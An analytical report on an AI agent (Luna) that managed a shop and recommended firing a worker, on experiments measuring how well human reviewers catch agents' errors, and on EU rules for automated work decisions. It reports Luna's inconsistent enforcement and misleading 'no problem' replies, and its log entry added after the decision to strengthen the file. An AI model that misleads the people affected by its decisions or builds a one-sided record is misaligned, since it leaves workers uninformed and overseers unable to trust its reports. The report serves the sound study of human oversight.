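Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning under the attendance policy, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal.

One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. When the employee wrote one morning that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna told them it was no problem and not to rush, because the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

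By this time Luna no longer had the handbook containing its own policy in its limited working memory, and nothing prompted it to look for a copy. An ordinary program could have avoided the problem by comparing clock-in times with the staff schedule and alerting a person to the third late arrival within 30 days.

The lab's staff eventually stepped in. The store's logs, as reported by Mint, TechFeed and Profil's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian magazine's account, give this sequence:

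1. Staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook.
2. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, because its records contained no earlier formal step.
3. Staff told Luna that people at the lab had already held several formal conversations with the employee, which included a written warning.
4. A staff member mentioned the constant lateness and other problems, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person.
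5. Luna reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
6. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Besides lateness, Luna's case for dismissal cited breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. In one incident, described in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway.

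After the recommendation, the employee also left the shop unattended during a shift, and Luna ordered them to come back. Luna wrote in the log that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit". Anyone who later reviews a dismissal should see the file as it stood when the employer decided, because entries added after that can make a weak decision look well founded.

Press reports disagree about whether Luna had warned the employee. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports repeated warnings from Luna, and The Next Web mentions months of warnings and extra training. The logs are better evidence, and in them Luna noted that it had no formal step on file. The formal warnings seem to have come from the lab's staff.

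Reports also differ on which model Luna was running at the time. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs' announcement of 14 August, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, gives Claude Opus 4.8. The lab chose the model, so Opus 4.8 is almost certainly right. In a separate incident in July, Luna was running Claude Fable 5 when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and it logged "no issue".

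### Who made the decision

Andon Labs presents the case as the first known dismissal of a human by an AI boss. The lab also concedes that "we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Lukas Petersson, its co-founder and chief executive, acknowledged that the question about whether the shop was the right place for the employee was leading.

Luna did contribute to the decision, since nobody ordered it to recommend dismissal and it could have settled on the improvement plan. But it had done nothing for months on its own, and when staff first asked, it chose a warning. The lab's staff raised the matter, supplied the decisive facts, asked the leading question, approved Luna's answer and ended the employment. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* fairly calls this a human-steered process.

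In the final review, staff were checking a recommendation they had helped to produce, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. A firm could repeat a question until its agent gave the answer a manager wanted, then record that answer as the agent's recommendation, approved by a human. To prevent this, the record should include the agent's first answer and everything people told it afterwards, and the final reviewer should be someone who took no part in the conversation.

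The lab also judged the dismissal by a fairly easy test. Petersson said staff would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and noted that the shop had a clearly stated policy. But the policy counted unexcused late arrivals, and Luna kept excusing them. An employee whose manager replies "no problem at all" might reasonably think lateness is acceptable. This objection is much weaker if the lab made clear in its own conversations with the employee that Luna's reassurances didn't count. A reviewer should have checked whether it did, and heard the employee's side, before approving the dismissal.

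Many employers would have dismissed this person, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and had earlier received formal warnings. Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed them much sooner. Felix Carson, who also works at the shop and strongly dislikes having an AI as his boss, told reporters he agreed. Luna's leniency probably kept the employee in work longer, but it also meant that the agent's own messages gave no sign that the job was at risk.

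The two-week plan would have been easier to reverse. If the employee had kept arriving late, the lab could still have dismissed them after losing some more opening hours. If the lab later found a mistake in the file, it could have apologised and withdrawn the plan, whereas a dismissed employee may already have taken another job or fallen behind on rent. When an agent offers a milder option like this one, the reviewer should record why it wasn't enough.

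### The same case with other models

*AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, a post by Andon Labs, also reports a test of whether the outcome depended on the model. The lab replayed the dismissal three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the lab did not explain why. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

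Each model was run only three times. A model that recommended dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time, so the four models may be less consistent than they look. The replays also started from a case that people had already noticed and brought to the agent, so they are evidence of what a model recommends when asked, not of whether any of the seven would have raised the lateness unprompted.

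Because models differ, a firm that switches its agent to a new one may change how readily the agent recommends dismissal, even if the handbook and instructions stay the same. Petersson told the magazine Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in following goals. If he is right, the leniency may not last, and the firm should test a new model on a few old cases before letting it manage anyone.

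The models agreed much more about hiring. After the dismissal, Luna favoured hiring a candidate who had missed the first interview and had changed jobs often. The models also favoured this in all 21 replays, and treated the frequent job changes as broad experience. When the lab reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they switched to asking for references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

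Luna later became less cautious. Although it couldn't reach any of the candidate's references, it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate, as happened in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made at least one confirmed reference a condition of the job. Luna couldn't get one, so the candidate wasn't hired. A firm could build the same condition into its software by blocking any offer until a person had recorded a conversation with a referee.

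## How well human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

Every checkpoint depends on the reviewer noticing problems. A rule that blocks a job offer until someone has spoken to a referee, for example, helps only if that person listens for signs of trouble. The cost calculation for the shopfront errand assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong actions, but people caught far fewer in recent experiments with planted errors.

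### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial plants, that people who supervise a machine gradually lose the skill to take over when it fails, because the machine does the routine work that would keep them in practice. She also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

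An owner who has booked photographers herself knows that a perfect rating from three reviews means little, but one who has only approved an agent's choices may never learn this.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable and often defer to its advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, produces two kinds of error. The owner might overlook a missed visit because the software raised no alert, or she might approve the agent's first choice of photographer even though his profile shows he lives two hours away.

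Rare errors are particularly easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so its reviewer may catch a smaller share of them, though the agent will usually still do less harm overall.

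### What people approve when a coding agent asks

Most evidence about agents comes from programming, where they have been widely used the longest. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After roughly 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

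Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Neither figure shows whether people interrupted at the right moments.

By August 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, according to Anthropic. Users approve 97% of single actions, which is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so the high rate isn't good evidence of trust either.

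A better test is to plant an error and count how many people catch it. Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

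Even fairly fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no projects of their own to lose. People might be more careful with their own files or money.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied errors that are harder to see. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python to do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

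The researchers also recorded how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| The extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people checked something that couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

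A reviewer of the shopfront photographs could make the same mistake by checking only that every picture is sharp and shows a shop. To find an outdated address, she has to compare the location with this year's list.

Knowledge of the work helped more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relationship with success. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the 39% average is a poor guide to any particular kind of mistake.

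### Human decisions on AI hiring advice

Choosing among applicants differs from checking code because there may be no single right answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased advice affects the choice. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the US. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five male applicants for interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

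Participants therefore had to pick a majority from one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst:

| AI's advice | Share of advice favouring white applicants | Chance that participants favoured them |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
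| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices were almost identical to it. They resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. Even people who rated the advice as poor moved towards it in some conditions.

No single choice in this experiment was necessarily a mistake, because the applicants were equally qualified. A reviewer could defend each of a hundred decisions and still reproduce the AI's bias across them, and she would need to look at the decisions together to notice it.

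The AI in this study was simulated, and the participants were online volunteers, many with little hiring experience. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, explained in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that researchers can almost never get real hiring data. The researchers also excluded the 345 of the original 2,300 decisions (15%) in which the reviewer picked the unqualified applicant, an obvious mistake that the AI had not encouraged.

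Professionals followed AI advice much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and picked one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a set of sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

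About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI.

Neither group followed its AI very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

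The advice still affected who was hired. Professionals favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the biased AI. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, because people also overrode its advice in favour of applicants they already preferred.

People followed the AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, probably because the choices were so different. Wilson and colleagues' participants had equally good applicants and little time, so the AI's advice could easily decide their choice. The professionals in Europe had applicants who differed in age, education and interview score, and were paid for choosing well. In both experiments, a biased AI changed the outcome even though a person made every decision. A firm can't assume that its reviewer will remove the agent's bias, or that the reviewer is unbiased.

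The largest study, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), tested AI in a different hiring role, as an interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that handled about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and decided whether to make an offer.

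About 60% of recruiters predicted lower-quality interviews from the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

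Recruiters gave less weight to interview scores when the AI had conducted the interview. Among walk-in applicants, a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after an interview with the recruiter, but by only about 4 after one with the AI. Scores on an independent language test counted for more after an AI interview. With controls for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the gap was smaller but still clear. The recruiters were apparently wary of interviews they hadn't conducted themselves.

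This is encouraging for a firm that wants its agent to collect information and a person to decide. But the researchers planted no errors and the AI made no hiring recommendations, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. The study also suggests that careful review takes time. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as the human ones.

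### From code to workers and payments

There seem to be no published experiments in which people review an agent's offers and payments to marketplace workers. Even for software, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore useful as a warning about what can happen, but it is a poor basis for predicting results at any particular firm.

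Hiring requests should in some ways be easier to review than computer commands. "Pay $35 for a photograph of 12 Mill Street" is much plainer than a long command, and an owner spending her own money has a reason to read it. She also receives fewer requests. Programmers reject an agent's plans fairly often, and reviewing a plan for ten visits is probably more like reviewing one of those plans than like answering the fiftieth request to run a command.

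But code is much easier to check in one respect, because a programmer can often run it and see whether it fails. An offer that gives a photographer last year's address still goes through, and the mistake appears only when she arrives. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily dealt with visible failures, so their results for hidden defects are the better comparison for hiring.

Reviewing payments falls somewhere between reviewing code and reviewing hiring advice. The correct amount, recipient and number of payments should already be on record, so software can check payments against that record and leave the reviewer to investigate mismatches. There is often no such record for the choice of a worker, so the experiments on hiring advice are more relevant there than those on code.

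*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to assess its actions while it works. For example, if an agent hires photographers, a reviewer who sees only their excellent photographs would not learn that the agent had told two photographers to climb onto a roof.

### What may improve a review

A reviewer could record her own choice before seeing the agent's. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study showed no significant racial preference without advice, so choosing first might preserve that judgement, although the study didn't test it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021, in an experiment with 199 people. Making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked the most effective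 designs least.

For the shopfront errand, choosing all ten photographers twice would take more work than it saved. The owner could choose independently for one or two shops, then compare her choices with the agent's. For a permanent job, making this comparison every time would be reasonable.

Giving reviewers better information can also help, particularly when a request contains very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that some products ask only whether to allow an action, while others show the raw command or add an explanation of the risk. Of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved a request that didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. A hiring request that gives only a worker's number and a price likewise doesn't show the reviewer what approving it would do.

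Giving reviewers more information doesn't guarantee better decisions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Showing the rejected alternatives isn't enough either, since Wilson and colleagues' participants could read all five applications and still followed the AI. The reviewer probably needs a specific question to answer, such as which fact about the second-ranked photographer would have put her first.

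Evidence can change whom recruiters pick. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw a report on each applicant's AI interview chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills, as assessed by the AI. Hiring managers then interviewed the chosen applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. A firm could test its own screening the same way, because a manager who doesn't know how an applicant was selected can't simply agree with the agent.

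Giving reviewers fewer requests should help, but probably not enough on its own, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they tired. The people who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Fewer requests will help most if reviewers spend the time saved on those that remain.

Planted errors can show whether the owner catches the agent's mistakes. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. A firm could occasionally add a false request to the owner's queue, such as an offer with last year's address or a second payment for the same visit. The software must discard the request whatever she decides, so no real worker receives it. Reviewers should know such tests happen, or they may feel tricked and stop trusting the system.

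Catching an error may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, but that group had just six people, so the true drop may be much smaller. Still, one test at the start of the year is unlikely to keep reviewers attentive all year.

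Feedback looks more promising. After the same participants saw their results halfway through the study, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the improvement. They checked about as often as before and their confidence hardly changed, but they were better at recognising the defects.

Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, and two who each catch 13.6% would together catch about 25%. But people often miss the same things. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test, with software as one of the reviewers. Its automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught just 6 of those, or 5%. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

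The second reviewer therefore needs different information or a different task. One person could check the addresses against the firm's own list while another reads the instructions for anything unsafe. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own. As Luna's case showed, the second reviewer should also be someone who had no part in shaping the agent's recommendation.

Reviewers also need enough time. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is the time it took to make the repair, so a longer deadline alone might not lead reviewers to fix as many more defects. But reviewers who are expected to make a decision every ten seconds don't have time for most useful checks.

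Giving reviewers the authority to refuse is harder than giving them time. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A written rule could help, for example one that lets reviewers refuse any task they consider unsafe without asking their manager or having the delay counted against them.

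A refusal must also stop the agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. If the owner refuses to send anyone into a private yard, the software should apply that refusal to every later offer for that address, including offers to other workers.

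### Is the reviewer there only to take the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the person shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

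Someone who reviews a hiring agent's offers could easily be blamed for a mistake she had little chance of catching. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 offers a day, and one of them sends a photographer onto an unsafe roof. The log shows the employee's name and the time of her approval, but not that she had about a minute for each offer or that the approval request didn't mention the roof. Her employer can then treat the accident as her mistake, even though the employer chose her workload and the approval screen.

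The experiments give this objection considerable support. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving a user final approval isn't enough to make her meaningfully responsible, because she may not understand the work well enough to judge it. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a takeover button doesn't prove that human control is effective.

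Defenders of review can reply that it is useful even when it catches few errors, partly because an agent may repeat the same mistake. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing an old address each time she sees one, she has about a 77% chance of noticing at least one in ten separate requests, and can then stop the whole errand. This holds only if each request gives her an independent chance to notice. If she doesn't know that the list has changed, she will miss all ten.

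A firm can also learn things from review that it would otherwise miss. For example, a reviewer who keeps refusing offers because the address is missing has found a fault in the request form. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents working with a person performed better than agents working alone, but the people in those systems could steer the agent during the task, which is much more than approving or refusing its requests.

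Records of reviews are useful even when the reviewer misses a mistake. A photographer who was denied payment can challenge the decision more easily if the firm can show what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and why she agreed. Review may also deter people from misusing the agent. An employee who wanted to use it to hire a friend at an inflated price might hesitate if a colleague had to approve the offer. This deterrent effect is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it, and there is little reason to expect the same effect on the agent.

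The case for keeping a human reviewer doesn't justify blaming her for everything she misses. A fair record of an approval would include the exact screen she saw, how many requests she handled that day and how long she had to decide. The company should also name the person who sets her workload and hold that person responsible for it. If the company can't show that she had a realistic chance of noticing the problem, her name on the approval is poor evidence that she was at fault.

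### What an operator should measure

An operator can find out how good its reviewers are by tracking four things:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Requests refused or changed, divided by all requests decided | A low rate may mean a careless reviewer or a very good agent |
| Errors caught | Planted errors refused, divided by planted errors shown | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
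| Decision time | Time from opening a request to deciding on it | The reviewer may leave the request open while doing something else |
| Later reversals | Approvals and refusals that the firm later found to be wrong, each divided by its own total | The firm counts only the mistakes that somebody finds |

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who refuses 60% of the wrong requests and 8% of the good ones will refuse 106 in total, 30 of them errors. A reviewer who refuses 106 at random will have the same refusal rate but catch only about five errors.

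Planted errors can distinguish between these two reviewers, but only if the firm uses enough of them. A reviewer who catches 6 out of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. A small firm may need months to plant 100 errors without filling the review queue with tests. The firm should also count each kind of error separately, since a reviewer may catch most wrong prices but miss many unsafe instructions.

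Decision times are most useful at the extremes. Nobody can compare ten addresses with a list in four seconds, but a longer time is weaker evidence of care, and so is a lot of activity on the screen. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that counted keystrokes could have rated the better reviews as idle.

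Someone has to recheck a random sample of decisions, including refusals, to find later reversals. The firm should also use workers' complaints, since a photographer sent to the wrong street will often report the mistake before an auditor finds it. It should compare outcomes across groups of applicants where the law allows.

Reviewers should see these results too. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A firm that uses the numbers mainly to punish people will probably get more refusals, because a reviewer who refuses everything never misses a planted error. The firm should therefore report how many good requests reviewers refused as well as how many errors they caught.

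The results may show that a review doesn't work. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argued in a policy brief that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. If the owner catches only 2 of 20 planted wrong addresses, she probably catches fewer than one in three overall. The firm should then have software check every address against this year's list, and should give her more time to read the instructions and question the choice of workers.

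## What the law requires of human review

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate which decisions a person has to make, what that person must know and whether they can change the result. They don't set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Legislators wrote most of these laws with employers and ride-hailing companies in mind, so it isn't always clear how they apply to an AI agent that hires strangers for small tasks.

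The legal requirements for human review depend largely on where the work takes place. Suppose one of the ten shops is in Milan, one in Lyon and one in San Francisco.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly in every member state. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

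The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person. An agent that rejected applicants for a permanent job by itself would therefore probably need one of the exceptions to the ban on such automated decisions. Missing out on a single $35 visit is probably too minor to count as a significant effect, but losing the account through which a photographer earns most of her income would count.

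A decision can fall under Article 22 even if an employee approves it. Four Uber drivers went to court after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and two employees on its risk team had made the final decision. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the first court accepted this as human intervention because the two employees had to agree.

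In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had instructed the employees in its internal rules to consider facts beyond the software's output. But Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing that driver's account, which made real human involvement plausible.

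Uber also said that its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber couldn't show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Oddly, that summary ends by stating that the human involvement was meaningful in all the cases, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* and BDK Advokati both report that the court rejected Uber's defence.

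Uber lost largely for lack of evidence, so two reviewers might be enough in another case. But the ruling does mean that a log with only a reviewer's name and the time of her approval is weak protection. A marketplace that bans a photographer for submitting someone else's picture should be able to show what the reviewer examined besides the software's finding, and that somebody asked the photographer about it.

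The same court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked for information about their fraud scores, their earning profiles and how it allocated rides. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that across the Uber and Ola cases the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and closing accounts as automated decisions. A hiring agent makes similar decisions when it chooses a photographer and sets her fee.

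A pending case against Uber may settle how far Article 22 limits automated decisions about pay and work. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber breaches the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of the case, and no court has ruled on them.

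A ranking may also count as a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German credit agency, in what Biber describes as its first case on Article 22. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, a marketplace whose top-ranked worker nearly always gets the job might be making the decision, even though the client confirms the hire.

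If the owner's firm is in the US, the GDPR may not apply to it. The regulation covers organisations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and hiring one photographer in Lyon may not count as either. A marketplace that signs up workers in France is offering them a service, so it would find it harder to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply.

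### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, adds stronger rights for people who find work through digital platforms. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still choose workers, assign tasks and set prices.

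Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so. Because the right covers decisions that software only supported, a platform still has to explain a decision when an employee approved the software's recommendation.

The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding decisions. Without that protection, reviewers who feared for their jobs would have little real authority. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers.

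A platform that closes an account or refuses to pay for work must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If software refused to pay for the Milan photograph, the photographer could request a review, and the platform would have two weeks to reply in writing. If the refusal had infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it within two weeks or compensate her. The directive appears to count the correction period from the original decision, so a photographer who waited ten days to complain might get her reply after the correction was due. National laws may have to clarify this.

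Self-employed workers have most of these rights too, but the rules on explanation and review exclude "business users", whom an older EU regulation defines as people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online platform. A photographer who works only for firms wouldn't meet that definition, but one who also takes family portraits through the same marketplace might, and could lose the right to a review just because of the portraits.

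The directive also affects whether a worker counts as an employee. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform disproves it. Courts have disagreed about this for years. According to JURIST, the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers workers' rights in 2021, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. Taking one photograph for an AI agent is probably too brief a job to create an employment relationship, however detailed the request, but daily assignments from the same agent might.

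### Whether the directive covers an agent's hiring

A business is a "digital labour platform" under the directive only if it meets all four parts of a test. A marketplace for agents and the owner's firm would fare differently:

| Part of the test | Marketplace for agents | Firm whose agent books ten photographers |
|---|---|---|
| It provides a service at least partly online | Yes | No, it buys one |
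| Someone requests the service | Yes, the client | No, unless the firm sells the visits to its own customers |
| Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of the service | Yes if it plays a significant role in matching; no if it only displays adverts | Usually no |
| It uses automated systems to monitor workers or to take or support decisions about them | Yes if its own software ranks, matches or suspends workers | Yes, its agent |

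OpenTrain and Upwork probably pass the whole test for work done in the EU, because their own software ranks applicants or matches freelancers to jobs. RentAHuman holds the money, confirms bookings and settles disputes, so it does more than display adverts. But it could argue that it doesn't match anyone, because the client's agent searches the profiles and picks the worker.

The directive may not cover an agent that works for a client. Its preamble extends a platform's duties to systems that an outside company runs on the platform's behalf, but a client's agent acts for the client. If such an agent ranked the Milan photographer last because of a bad rule, she would lose as much as if the marketplace had done it, yet she might have no right under the directive to an explanation from either the client or the marketplace.

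The owner's firm would normally be the customer, not the platform. It could count as the platform if it sold shopfront inspections to retail chains and had its agent dispatch a photographer for each order. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a common misconception that the directive applies only to delivery and transport apps. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, based on the views of employment lawyers, says the definition is likely to cover businesses that few people would call platforms. Both sources advise employers, who have reason to prepare for a broad reading, and no court has yet tested that reading.

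The directive covers any platform that organises work performed in the EU, so a marketplace can't avoid it by moving abroad. But it doesn't protect ordinary employees. The staff of a shop in Milan with an AI manager like Luna would have to rely on dismissal law, the GDPR and, later, the AI Act.

### Which countries have acted

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted three of these, all but Lithuania, in *EU* (2026), and found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

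Spain and Belgium already presume that platform workers are employees, and Europinione reports that Malta and Cyprus give them employee status. Poland's draft law would extend the presumption to intermediaries, which the directive doesn't require.

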